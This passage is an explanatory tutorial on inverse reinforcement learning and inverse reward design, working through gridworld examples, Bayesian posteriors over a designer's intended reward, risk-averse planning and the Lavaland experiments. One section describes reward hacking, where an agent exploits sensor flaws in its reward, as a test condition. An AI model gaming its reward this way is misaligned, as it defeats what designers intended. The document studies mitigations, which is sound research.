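# Inferring the Intended Reward from a Trained Policy: Inverse Reinforcement Learning on Top of Reinforcement Learning

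## Rewards, policies and the two directions of inference

In reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that scores what an agent does, and a training procedure searches for behaviour with a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works in the opposite direction. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines it as inferring an agent's reward function from its policy or its observed behaviour. The agent is often a person, such as a driver whose skill engineers want a machine to learn. It can also be a robot or a language model that was itself trained by reinforcement learning. The designer of such an agent already has the reward used in training, but she may have made a mistake in writing it, so that it differs from what she wanted. IRL can help infer what she wanted, because the behaviour that her reward produces in the setting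 she had in mind is evidence of it.

### A robot in a small yard

Both directions of inference start from a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, a reward function, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on the present state and action and not on the earlier history. A yard of six cells has all the parts:

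| start (dirt) | grass | target |
|---|---|---|
| dirt | dirt | dirt |

The state is the cell a robot occupies. Each action moves it one cell up, down, left or right within the yard, and a run ends at the target. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. A policy assigns a probability to each action in each state.

Suppose the robot receives 10 for entering the target, −4 for entering a grass cell and −1 for entering a dirt cell. This reward is linear, meaning that a trajectory's total reward, or return, is the sum of the weights (10, −4, −1) times the feature counts, which are the number of times the robot enters each kind of cell. The short route, which moves right twice, enters one grass cell and the target, so its return is 10 − 4 = 6. The detour along the bottom row enters three dirt cells and the target, so its return is higher, at 10 − 3 = 7.

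Many formulations add a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. They multiply the reward at step t (counting from zero) by γ^t before adding it to the return. With γ = 0.9, the short route has a return of −4 + 9 = 5 and the detour only about 4.6, because the detour reaches the target two steps later. The short route is now the best one, even though the weights are the same. An observer who wants to infer the weights from the route therefore needs to know the discount factor too. The rest of the example uses no discounting (γ = 1).

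Reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward. In a world of six cells, a computer can compare the routes directly. In larger worlds, the learning algorithm tries actions, records the rewards that follow, and makes the actions that lead to more reward more probable. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible expected return. Training may not reach one, so "trained policy" below means whatever policy training has produced.

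### From the policy back to a reward

Kalman posed a version of the inverse problem in control theory in 1964, under the name inverse optimal control. Stuart Russell raised it for learning agents in 1998, and Ng and Russell (2000) worked it out for Markov decision processes in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They wanted the reward and not merely a copy of the policy because a reward is the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", a line quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, give the example of an expert who drives quickly across a city. A robot that copies the expert's turns has no turn to copy at a junction the expert never visited, but a robot that has inferred the expert's preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan its own route.

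A policy does not yield a reward by itself, however. Say that an observer knows the yard, knows that the target is worth 10 and dirt −1, and wants to find the weight on grass. She puts the robot at the start many times, and it sets off downwards in 73% of the runs and to the right in 27%. If the robot only ever takes best actions, then the two moves must be equally good, which puts grass at exactly −3. If the robot makes random errors, and makes costly errors less often, then the detour must be the better route and grass must be worse than −3. How much worse depends on how error-prone the robot is. The observed frequencies are the same in each case. What differs is the behavioural model, the assumed rule that links an agent's reward to its policy, and no IRL method can do without one. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement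 Learning*, most current algorithms assume one of three: optimality, Boltzmann rationality or maximum causal entropy. (Even with the model settled, many rewards usually fit one policy, a difficulty that has a section of its own below.)

Ng and Russell assumed that the observed policy is optimal, meaning that it gives positive probability only to actions with the highest action value. The action value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts optimally from then on. At the start of the yard, Q is 6 for moving right and 7 for moving down, so an optimal policy never moves right there. Ng and Russell described the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. Because this set is large, they proposed picking the reward that separates the observed policy most sharply from other policies. They derived three algorithms. Two require the entire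 policy to be known, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories, which they considered more realistic. For a trained policy, knowing the entire policy is arguably the more realistic case, since whoever holds the system can run it from any state as often as she likes.

Optimality is a harsh assumption about people, and a single slip by the demonstrator can rule out the correct reward. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses better actions more often but not always:

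P(a | s) ∝ exp( Q(s, a) / α )

The positive number α sets the amount of noise. As α shrinks towards zero the agent becomes optimal, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin toss. In the yard, with α = 1 and grass at −4, the robot moves down at the start with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻¹), or 73%. If the observer sees this frequency and assumes α = 1, she concludes that grass weighs −4. If she assumes α = 2, she concludes from the same frequency that it weighs −5.

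*Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) uses this model to combine prior knowledge with the expert's actions, which gives a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single answer. In the yard example, suppose the observer initially thinks the weight on grass is equally likely to be −4 or −2. At −2 the short route is better (8 against 7), and a Boltzmann-rational robot with α = 1 would move down only 27% of the time, compared with 73% at −4. One observed move down therefore shifts the odds towards −4 by a factor of 73/27, or about 2.7, and three such moves shift them by a factor of about 20. The probability of −2 never reaches zero, whereas under the optimality assumption a single move down would have ruled it out.

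### Maximum entropy and maximum causal entropy

After Ng and Russell but before the Bayesian version, *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) avoided the ambiguity. If the reward is linear in known features, a learner whose average feature counts match the expert's gets the same average reward as the expert, whatever the weights are. The algorithm comes close to the expert's performance even though it may never find the expert's reward. This is useful for imitation but does not help much in working out what the expert wanted. Skalse and Abate likewise say that an inferred reward must be right if it is supposed to reveal intentions, but need not be if it merely helps a machine to imitate.

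Many possible policies can match the same feature counts. In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues used the principle of maximum entropy to choose among them. Of all the probability distributions over trajectories that match the demonstrated feature counts, they chose the one with the highest entropy, because it is the most random and so assumes the least beyond the data. In a deterministic environment, this distribution makes the probability of a trajectory proportional to the exponential of its return. In the yard, the detour (return 7) is then e ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the short route (return 6).

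*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) sets the problem up as maximising entropy subject to the constraint that the policy's feature counts match the demonstrator's. Each feature has a multiplier that penalises a mismatch, and these multipliers are the reward weights. The algorithm alternates between computing the policy for the current weights and updating the weights. It raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects more of than this policy does, and lowers the weight of any feature that the demonstrator collects less of. For example, if the demonstrator steps on grass less often than the computed policy does, the weight on grass goes down.

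When the environment is random, the 2008 version is biased towards actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes, because it maximises the entropy of the whole trajectory, which includes the environment's randomness as well as the agent's. Ziebart's later work (2010) replaced trajectory entropy with causal entropy, which measures only the randomness of each action given what the agent knows when it acts. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes the change as removing the "bonus entropy" that comes from the environment. The two versions are the same when only the agent's choices are random, as in the yard.

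As a behavioural model, maximum causal entropy describes an agent that maximises expected return plus α times the entropy of its own action choices. The resulting policy has the same exponential form as the Boltzmann-rational one, with a different quantity inside:

P(a | s) ∝ exp( Q_soft(s, a) / α )

Q values the future by the single best next action, whereas Q_soft uses α times the logarithm of the sum of exp(Q_soft / α) over all next actions. If two next actions are equally good, with value v each, Q uses v and Q_soft uses v + α log 2. The model therefore favours actions that leave several good options open. Skalse and Abate give the example of a traveller choosing between a direct train and a slightly faster route with several changes. An optimal agent takes the faster route, but a person who knows that she may miss a connection may well take the direct train. The entropy term roughly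 captures this kind of caution.

An analyst's choice among these models depends partly on how much computation each requires. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that Bayesian IRL, despite its advantages, had only worked in fairly simple settings such as small grids, while methods based on maximum causal entropy had worked on simulated robots with continuous movement.

### What Alice wrote and what she meant

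So far the unknown has been the reward that the agent's behaviour serves, but for a trained policy that is usually the wrong reward to infer. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why with the example of an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, and her reward favours reaching the target quickly and staying off the grass where possible. She does not consider lava, and when the robot encounters some, it drives into it.

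Three rewards need separate names. The written reward, called the "proxy" reward in the literature, is the function Alice gives the learner. The intended reward, called the "true" reward, is the function that would express what she wants. It includes a heavy penalty for lava. The recovered reward is what an inference method returns, either one function or a distribution over many.

Suppose Alice wrote her reward for the six-cell yard and the robot trained there. Her written weights are 10 for the target, −4 for grass, −1 for dirt and 0 for lava, which she left out. Her intended weights are the same except for −100 on lava. The yard has no lava, so the two rewards give every trajectory the same return and lead to the same policy under all three behavioural models. If lava replaces the grass cell, the written reward gives the short route 10 and the detour 7, and the robot drives straight across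 the lava. The intended reward would have given the short route −90.

A better IRL method could not have found the −100. Even if the observer had the robot's complete policy, the correct behavioural model, unlimited computing power and a lucky way of choosing among all the rewards that fit, the best she could recover is the reward Alice wrote, including its mistaken 0 for lava. The policy came from that reward, and Alice's intentions affected the robot only through what she wrote down.

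The inference can also rule out the intended reward. Suppose Alice does not really mind the robot crossing one strip of grass, so her intended weight is −2, but she wrote −4 without much thought. The robot takes the detour. A weight of −2 would make the short route optimal, so an observer who assumes the robot is optimal correctly excludes −2 as the robot's weight. But if the observer treats the robot's reward as the one Alice intended, she wrongly excludes −2 as Alice's intended weight too.

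Inferring the intended reward from the written one requires a further assumption about Alice. This assumption is a designer model, a rule that links the reward a designer intends to the reward she writes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it leads to behaviour in the training environment that is good by her intended reward. If Alice's intended weight on grass is −2, the detour loses her one point (7 instead of 8), which a designer could easily overlook. If she liked grass, at +5, the detour would lose her eight points (7 instead of 15), and she would probably have noticed and changed the reward. So −2 remains plausible and +5 becomes improbable. The yard contains no evidence about lava, so every weight on lava stays as probable as it was before. The robot's uncertainty about lava then gives it a reason for caution that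 it would not have if it took the written reward literally.

The two-step scheme applies this assumption using IRL. The first step derives the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, either by solving the decision process or by training a policy. In Alice's yard this behaviour is the detour, with feature counts of one target cell, three dirt cells, no grass and no lava. The second step treats the behaviour as if it were a demonstration by someone who holds the intended reward, and runs IRL on it to obtain a distribution over intended rewards. The noise that IRL normally uses to model a demonstrator's errors now represents Alice's errors in choosing weights. A parameter β sets how close to optimal her choice is assumed to be, and raising it has the same effect as giving IRL more copies of the demonstration. Inverse reward design (IRD) is the Bayesian form of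 the scheme.

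## Inferring the intended reward from the behaviour a written reward produces

A designer who writes a reward has an idea of good behaviour and some expectation of what the robot would do with each reward she could give it. She looks for the reward that will make it behave best. IRD assumes the one she settled on is approximately the best choice and infers from it what she probably wanted.

### The reward design problem

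In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) formalised the designer's problem. Their formulation has an agent that learns from rewards, a set of reward functions the agent could have, a distribution over the environments it may face, and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history in an environment. The optimal reward function is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness when the agent learns from it.

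This reward can differ a lot from the fitness function. In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. It gains a point of fitness for each time step when it is not hungry. Drinking earns no fitness, but the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. They tried 3,240 rewards, each assigning numbers to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. Every reward that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalized thirst. Performance peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and rewards that made avoiding thirst too attractive did badly. So a designer who cares only about hunger should still include thirst in the reward. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues call this the optimal reward problem and describe such rewards as a way to make up for an agent's limited computing resources.

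Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keep the problem but attribute the limitation to the designer, who can make mistakes. Their reward design problem has four parts: an intended reward, a world model (the training environment without a reward), a set of rewards the designer could write, and an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory under each of those rewards. An inverse reward design (IRD) problem has the same parts, except that the intended reward is unknown and the written reward is observed.

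Designers often write rewards by trial and error. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah et al., 2018) gives the example of an assistant that buys plane tickets. Its designer would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid a night flight. She first writes a reward that counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. After she adds a penalty for stops, the assistant picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted, and she considers the reward finished. It still omits her dislike of night flights, because nothing in the training environment reminded her of it.

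### From the written reward to the intended one

Let w be a set of intended weights and v a set of written weights, and let φ(v) be the average feature counts of the policy that v produces in the training environment. The product w · φ(v) is then the return of that policy by the intended reward. A perfect designer would choose v to make this number as large as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that she comes close, and they use the same exponential rule that describes a Boltzmann-rational agent:

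P(v | w) = exp( β w · φ(v) ) / Z(w)

Z(w) = Σ exp( β w · φ(v′) ), summed over every reward v′ that she could have written

This is the likelihood, the probability that she writes v if she intends w. The normalising constant Z(w) makes the probabilities of all the rewards she could write add up to 1. Given a prior P(w) over intended rewards, Bayes' rule turns the likelihood round and gives the posterior:

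P(w | v) ∝ P(w) exp( β w · φ(v) ) / Z(w)

The formula evaluates the written weights by the behaviour they produce and never compares v with w directly. A designer could write weights that differ greatly from her intended ones, such as a thirst penalty when she cares only about hunger, and the model would still count this as a good choice if the agent then behaves well. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) compares a reward to source code and the learning algorithm to a compiler that turns it into behaviour. In these terms, the designer judges her program by running it on only the inputs she has at hand.

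### An example with two routes and three rewards

Suppose Alice's training environment offers two routes to the target. Route A crosses 6 dirt cells, and route B crosses 2 dirt cells and 2 grass cells. The reward for reaching the target is the same on both routes, so the returns here omit it. Alice can write one of three sets of weights for dirt, grass and lava, and the same three sets are the candidates for her intended weights. The robot always takes the route with the higher return.

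| Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Return of A | Return of B | Robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (−1, −3, 0) | −6 | −8 | A |
| w2 = (−1, −3, −8) | −6 | −8 | A |
| w3 = (−1, −1, 0) | −6 | −4 | B |

Alice wrote w1. Take β = 1 and give the three candidates equal prior probability.

If she intended w1, then writing w1 or w2 would get her route A, worth −6, and writing w3 would get her route B, worth −8. The probability that she writes w1 is therefore e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 0.468. If she intended w2, the probability is the same, because neither route contains lava. If she intended w3, then route A would be worth −6 and route B −4, so the probability that she writes w1 is e⁻⁶ / (2e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or 0.107. Dividing each of these three probabilities by their sum gives a posterior of 0.45 for w1, 0.45 for w2 and 0.10 for w3.

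The effect of β is easy to see in this example:

| β | w1 | w2 | w3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |

At β = 0 Alice picks a reward at random, so the posterior equals the prior. When β is very large she never picks a reward that leads to the worse route, which rules out w3. But no value of β separates w1 from w2, because even a perfect designer has no reason to prefer one to the other in a place without lava. Mindermann and colleagues note more generally that a perfectly rational designer's choice shows only which of the available rewards is best in the training environment, not how she would rank the others.

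The odds between w1 and w2 therefore come entirely from the prior. If w1 had been nine times as probable as w2 beforehand, it would still be nine times as probable afterwards. The choice of prior thus matters for exactly the features that the training environment lacks. Hadfield-Menell told Daniel Filan on the AI X-risk Research Podcast that the original work used a Gaussian prior out of laziness, and that a better prior would allow more for the possibility of catastrophic failures.

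The robot in the example always takes the better route, whereas Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the designer expects a maximum entropy planner. Such a planner takes route A in 88% of runs under w1 or w2, and in 12% of runs under w3. The three rewards then produce more similar behaviour, so the posterior is slightly flatter, at 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14. A conference reviewer of their paper asked whether IRD needs the maximum entropy assumption. The exact posterior does not, because it works with any planner that supplies φ(v).

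### Why the normalising constant is expensive

All the evidence against w3 came from Z(w). The other factor, exp( β w · φ(v) ), is e⁻⁶ for all three candidates, because each gives dirt a weight of −1 and route A is all dirt. Without Z(w), the posterior would have stayed at one third each. A fourth candidate with a weight of 0 on every terrain would have scored e⁰ = 1, about 400 times as much as the others, just because it gives every route a high return. Z(w) corrects for this by accounting for how well Alice could have done, by the standard of w, with the other rewards available to her.

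Dividing by Z(w) also keeps the posterior the same when every route's count of a feature changes by the same amount. For example, if the robot counted its starting cell as dirt, each route would have one more dirt cell. This would multiply exp( β w · φ(v) ) and every term of Z(w) by the same factor, which would cancel. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this for any constant shift of the features.

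Computing Z(w), however, requires φ(v′) for every reward Alice could have written. The only way to find out what the robot would have done under a reward is to solve the training environment with that reward or train a robot on it. The example required three solutions, one for each row of the first table, although Alice wrote only one reward. With 20 features and ten possible weights for each, it would require 10²⁰ solutions. If the weights can take any value, the sum becomes an integral, and evaluating the integrand at each point requires solving a planning problem.

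Statisticians call such a likelihood doubly intractable because the posterior has a second normalising constant, which makes it add up to 1. The two constants are easy to confuse. The likelihood's is an integral over written rewards, while the posterior's is over intended rewards. Another reviewer of the paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues objected that the likelihood's integral should run over intended rewards, and raised the paper's score after they explained.

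Mindermann and colleagues point out that the likelihood's normalising constant takes more computation than the posterior's. Once the behaviour produced by every possible written reward is known, it can be stored and scored under any number of intended rewards, so the posterior's constant requires no further planning. For most of their experiments, they used a million candidate intended rewards and a much smaller pool of written ones. In the experiment where the designer could write any of the candidates, they had to reduce the number of candidates to 10,000 to make exact IRD feasible.

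### Two approximations

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose two ways around the problem. The first replaces the sum over all written rewards with a sum over a random sample of them, v₁ to v_N, plus one extra term for the candidate itself:

Ẑ(w) = exp( β w · φ(w) ) + Σ exp( β w · φ(vᵢ) )

(The published formula has no β in the extra term, which looks like a slip, since every term of the exact constant has one.) They report that the extra term helped in practice but do not say why. The example suggests that it helps by ensuring that the comparison always includes the behaviour the candidate favours. Suppose the random sample contained only w1 and w2, which both lead to route A. Without the extra term, Alice would appear to have no way of getting route B, so her writing w1 would be no evidence against w3, and all three candidates would stay at one third. With the extra term, the sum for w3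 includes the route that w3 itself would have produced, and the posterior becomes 0.43, 0.43 and 0.14.

The second approximation replaces the sum over rewards with a sum over trajectories ξ in the training environment:

Z(w) = ( Σ exp( w · φ(ξ) ) )^β

The sum in brackets is the normalising constant of maximum entropy IRL. If β independent demonstrations have average feature counts φ(v), the product of their probabilities is exp( β w · φ(v) ) divided by that sum raised to the power β. This is the IRD likelihood with the new constant, so the approximation is the two-step scheme with β as the number of demonstrations.

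In the example with β = 1, a demonstrator takes route A with probability e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸) = 0.88 under w1 or w2, and with probability 0.12 under w3. The posterior probabilities of w1, w2 and w3 are then 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06, whereas the exact calculation gives 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10.

The two versions differ slightly because the exact constant counts rewards, two of which lead to route A, while the other counts routes. If Alice could have written only w1 or w3, each route would have one reward and the two versions would agree. If she could have written a dozen rewards that lead to A and only one that leads to B, the exact odds of w1 against w3 would fall from 4.4 to 1.6, because she would be likely to end up with route A whatever she wanted. The version based on trajectories would give the same odds as before, since it treats Alice as if she picked routes directly.

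The versions can differ much more when β is large. Under a milder candidate with weights (−1, −2.25, 0), route A is better than B by only half a point, compared with two points under w1. With β = 10, a designer who intends the milder weights is almost as likely to write w1 as one who intends w1 itself (0.498 against 0.500), because a nearly perfect designer gets even a slight preference right. The approximation instead corresponds to ten demonstrations by someone who makes errors at a fixed rate. With a preference of half a point, this person would take route B 38% of the time, so ten runs in a row along A would be surprising. The approximation therefore makes the milder candidate about 32 times less likely than w1. Raising β in the approximation expresses more trust in the designer, but it also pushes the posterior towards rewards that strongly favour the observed behaviour.

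The first approximation still requires planning for each sampled reward and each candidate, and the second requires a similar calculation, a sum over trajectories, for each candidate. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues name planning as the bottleneck of their inference, although both approximations worked well enough in a small grid world to keep a cautious robot away from lava.

### Using the trained policy as the evidence

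The written reward v enters the posterior only through φ(v). Z(w) does not depend on which reward Alice wrote, because it sums over all the rewards she could have written. An observer who has never seen v can therefore compute the same posterior by measuring the trained policy's feature counts in the training environment.

Suppose the observer knows only that the robot takes route A. Two rewards lead to A, so the probability that Alice wrote one of them is 2 × 0.468 = 0.94 if she intended w1 or w2, and 2 × 0.107 = 0.21 if she intended w3. The factor of 2 cancels because it is the same for every candidate, which again leaves 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The number of rewards that lead to the observed behaviour always cancels in this way.

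If the observer uses the trajectory constant instead of the exact one, she needs only the feature counts, the training environment and a value for β, not a list of the rewards Alice could have written and a policy for each. The calculation is then ordinary maximum entropy IRL on the trained policy, except that the probabilities are for the reward Alice intended rather than the robot's own reward. In the example, w3 cannot be the robot's own reward, because the robot makes no errors, but it still has some probability of being the one Alice intended, because she does make errors.

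Because the inference uses only the behaviour that the written reward produces, the intended reward can have a different form from the written one. Mindermann and colleagues had simulated designers choose among simple linear rewards, and from those choices they inferred intended rewards with hundreds of terms for interactions between features.

The model also discards information. If Alice had written w2, with its −8 for lava, the posterior would have been the same as for w1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this, holding that rewards that lead to similar behaviour in the training environment should count as equally likely, whichever one the designer wrote. In the interview with Filan, Hadfield-Menell explained that the value of lava could not have affected anything during development, so he would not expect the designer to have thought hard about it. This is a good reason to distrust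 a 0 for a terrain she never thought about, but a much weaker reason to distrust a −8, which she is unlikely to have written without thinking about lava. This information cannot be recovered from the policy alone, so someone who also has the written reward should probably keep it.

Strictly speaking, φ(v) describes the behaviour that Alice expects from the robot. Hadfield-Menell gave Filan two interpretations of the training environment. It can be a real test site, such as a warehouse where a company builds mock living rooms and its engineers revise a household robot's reward until the robot behaves well there. It can also be the designer's mental picture of where the robot will work and how it will respond. If Alice revised her reward while watching the trained robot, its behaviour is the right evidence, even if training stopped short of the optimum, because she approved that behaviour.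 If she wrote the reward once and never watched the robot, the trained policy is good evidence only to the extent that she predicted it correctly.

### Reading a reward as an utterance

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare IRD to the pragmatic interpretation of language, in which a listener considers what the speaker could have said instead. "Some of the apples are red" usually suggests that not all of them are. The words do not strictly imply this, but a speaker who meant "all" would normally have said so.

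Models of this kind of inference use two levels of Bayesian reasoning. Suppose that either all the apples are red or only some are, with equal probability. A literal listener who hears "all" is certain that all are red, and one who hears "some" gives each possibility a probability of 1/2, since "some" is true in both cases. Now suppose a speaker knows which possibility is true and chooses each word in proportion to the probability this listener would give the truth after hearing it. If all the apples are red, she says "all" with probability 2/3 and "some" with probability 1/3. If only some are red, she always says "some". A pragmatic listener who reasons about this speaker and hears "some" concludes that the odds are three to one that not all the apples are red.

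In IRD, the literal listener is a robot that maximises whatever reward it receives. Alice is the speaker, and she chooses a reward for its effect on that robot. The pragmatic listener is whoever runs IRD. Z(w) corresponds to the alternatives, the other sentences she could have used. If Alice had meant w3, she would have written it with probability 0.79, so her choice of w1 is evidence against w3, just as saying "some" is evidence against "all". If she had meant w2, she would have been just as likely to write w1, so we can't infer from the 0 for lava which of the two she meant. Hadfield-Menell described this to Filan as being a good instruction follower, someone who asks what situation the speaker had in mind when she gave the instruction.

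The comparison also shows a simplification in the model. A speaker who knows that her listener infers more than she literally says may choose her words differently, the listener may then allow for that, and so on. In the model, Alice writes for a literal robot, even though the actual robot will run IRD on what she writes. Filan asked how many of these steps the model should include. Hadfield-Menell replied that this depends on how much the designer knows about where the robot will end up, and that the model is mainly for designers who do not think that far ahead. He added that the model leaves out a potentially large source of evidence, because designers do not choose their training environments at random. They tend to choose ones that bring out what they consider important, and if they realise that something is missing, they can add it.

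*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the model to several training environments, with the designer writing a separate reward for each. The extension assumes that, given her intended reward, she writes each one independently of the others, so the likelihoods multiply. Suppose Alice adds a second environment in which route C crosses 6 dirt cells and route D crosses 2 dirt cells and 2 lava cells. Of the three rewards, only w2 leads the robot along C, and she writes w2 there. With β = 1, the two written rewards together raise the probability of w2 from 0.45 to 0.99.

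## Acting on an uncertain reward: planning, tests and questions to the designer

A robot that has a posterior over intended rewards still needs a rule for choosing what to do. The most familiar rule, maximising expected reward, makes very little use of the uncertainty.

### Planning for the average and planning for the worst

In Alice's example, she wrote w1 for a place without lava, and IRD with β = 1 gave the three candidates probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. Suppose the robot now has to cross a place that does have lava. Route C crosses 2 dirt cells and 1 lava cell, and route D crosses 6 dirt cells. (These routes replace the earlier C and D.)

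| Weights (dirt, grass, lava) | Probability | Return of C | Return of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = (−1, −3, 0) | 0.45 | −2 | −6 |
| w2 = (−1, −3, −8) | 0.45 | −10 | −6 |
| w3 = (−1, −1, 0) | 0.10 | −2 | −6 |
| Average | | −5.6 | −6 |
| Worst case | | −10 | −6 |

A robot that takes the written reward literally crosses the lava. A robot that maximises expected reward also crosses, because the expected reward is −5.6 for crossing and −6 for avoiding the lava. It crosses even though it assigns a 45% probability to the reward under which crossing is a bad mistake.

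Only the mean of the posterior affects the robot's choice, because a route's return is w · φ, and the average of that over the posterior is the mean of w times φ. The robot would therefore choose the same route if it were certain that the weights were (−1, −2.8, −3.6). It can still be cautious if the mean weight on lava is low enough. If w2 had put lava at −9 instead of −8, the average return of C would have fallen just below −6 and the robot would have taken the detour. But with a prior centred on zero, the mean weight on lava stays at zero, which is the weight Alice wrote. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that maximising the expectation would in practice not differ much from following the written reward.

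Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead draw a set of weights from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose worst return over that set is highest. In the example this is D, with a worst return of −6 against −10.

This caution can also make the robot avoid things Alice would want. If she might love lava, we can add a fourth candidate for her intended weights, w4 = (−1, −3, +8). It explains her choice in the lava-free yard as well as w1 and w2 do, so w1, w2 and w4 now have a probability of 0.31 each and w3 has 0.07. Under w4, route C returns +6, which is 12 points better than D. The worst case for C is still −10, however, so the robot still takes the detour. Hadfield-Menell and his co-authors acknowledge that their robot would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold just as it avoids lava.

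Worst-case planning also ignores how probable the worst case is. If w2 had a probability of 1%, 100 samples would include it about 63% of the time, and the robot would then take the detour. A compromise is to maximise the conditional value at risk, which is the average return over a chosen worst fraction of the posterior. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) cites a method that does this to limit losses. With the three original candidates, the average return for C over the worst half of the posterior is −9.2, so a robot using this rule would also avoid the lava.

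Filan asked why a robot should not simply maximise expected utility. Hadfield-Menell answered that risk aversion lets a designer use the knowledge that some failures are catastrophic without having to specify it in the prior. He thought a prior with heavy tails, which gives extreme weights more probability, might represent the same knowledge. Filan pointed out that symmetric heavy tails would not help, because extreme values such as the −8 and +8 in the example cancel in the average. The prior would have to make disasters more likely than equally large benefits. Hadfield-Menell agreed, and said it might then be easier to change the robot's objective. So risk aversion here stands in for a belief that unfamiliar things are more often terrible than wonderful. Where that belief is false, risk aversion makes the robot do worse and brings no benefit.

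### Whole routes, single steps and a common zero

The robot can take the worst case over a whole trajectory or at each step separately. Suppose the new place has both lava and ice. One candidate reward assigns −8 to lava and 0 to ice, and another assigns 0 to lava and −8 to ice. A route that crosses one cell of each has a worst-case return of −8 if the robot scores the whole route under a single candidate. If the robot assumes the worst for each cell separately, the return is −16, although neither candidate gives the route that score.

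The step-by-step version is more cautious. It is also easier to plan with, because the lowest value of each cell is an ordinary reward that a standard planner can maximise. The trajectory version is no longer a Markov decision process, and the planner has to solve it by linear programming. In a preliminary comparison, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the step-by-step version substantially more robust. They suspect this is because the robot has only a limited sample of candidate rewards. The step-by-step version needs one sampled candidate that penalises lava and another that penalises ice, whereas the trajectory version needs a single candidate that penalises both.

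Both versions need a common reference point, because rewards are relative. If the robot scores each route relative to D, then D scores 0 under every candidate and C scores +4, −4 and +4. The worst case for C is −4, so the robot takes D. If it instead scores each route relative to C, then C always scores 0 and the worst case for D is −4, so the robot takes C. The choice changes only because the zero has moved. A robot that maximised expected reward would choose C both times.

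Hadfield-Menell told Filan that his first attempt at risk-averse planning failed completely for a related reason, which took him a long time to find. A designer's choice gives no information about a constant added to the whole reward function, so each sampled reward ended up with an arbitrary constant. When the planner took the minimum over the samples, it often selected the one with the lowest constant, regardless of what that sample implied about the route. The solution was to choose a point on which all the sampled rewards must agree. Because this choice also determines what the robot does when it is very uncertain, and cannot be inferred, the designer has to make it.

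Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. If the starting state is worth zero under every candidate, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the average feature counts from training are worth zero, the robot tries to collect the same features as in training. The third subtracts the logarithm of the normalising constant of maximum entropy IRL, so that a trajectory's score under each candidate is the logarithm of its probability. The second reference point worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this was because the test maps resembled the training maps, and they expect the right choice to depend on the situation.

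### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested IRD together with worst-case planning in Lavaland, a grid world with dirt, grass, lava and target cells. They generated training maps of 70% dirt and 30% grass, and test maps of 66.5% dirt, 28.5% grass and 5% lava. They compared a robot that took the written reward literally with robots that each used one of the two approximations to the IRD posterior, measuring the share of test runs in which the robot entered lava.

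In two of the four conditions, the robot could recognise the relevant features directly. In the first, Alice's problem, the robot had an indicator for lava, but nothing in training depended on its weight. The second tested reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting a flaw in its reward. The robot's two sensors both identified dirt, grass and target correctly in training, but on the test maps the first classified lava as grass and the second classified it as a target. A reward based on either sensor would have led to the same behaviour in training, so the posterior did not favour one over the other. The worst-case planner therefore headed for cells that both sensors identified as targets. In both conditions, the IRD robots entered lava less often than the literal one.

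The other two conditions were more realistic, because no feature stood for lava. The robot received 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The written reward was 1 for target, 0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. One condition fitted a linear reward directly to these numbers, using 1,000 examples of the three known terrains. The other trained a classifier to recognise those terrains and put the reward weights on its outputs.

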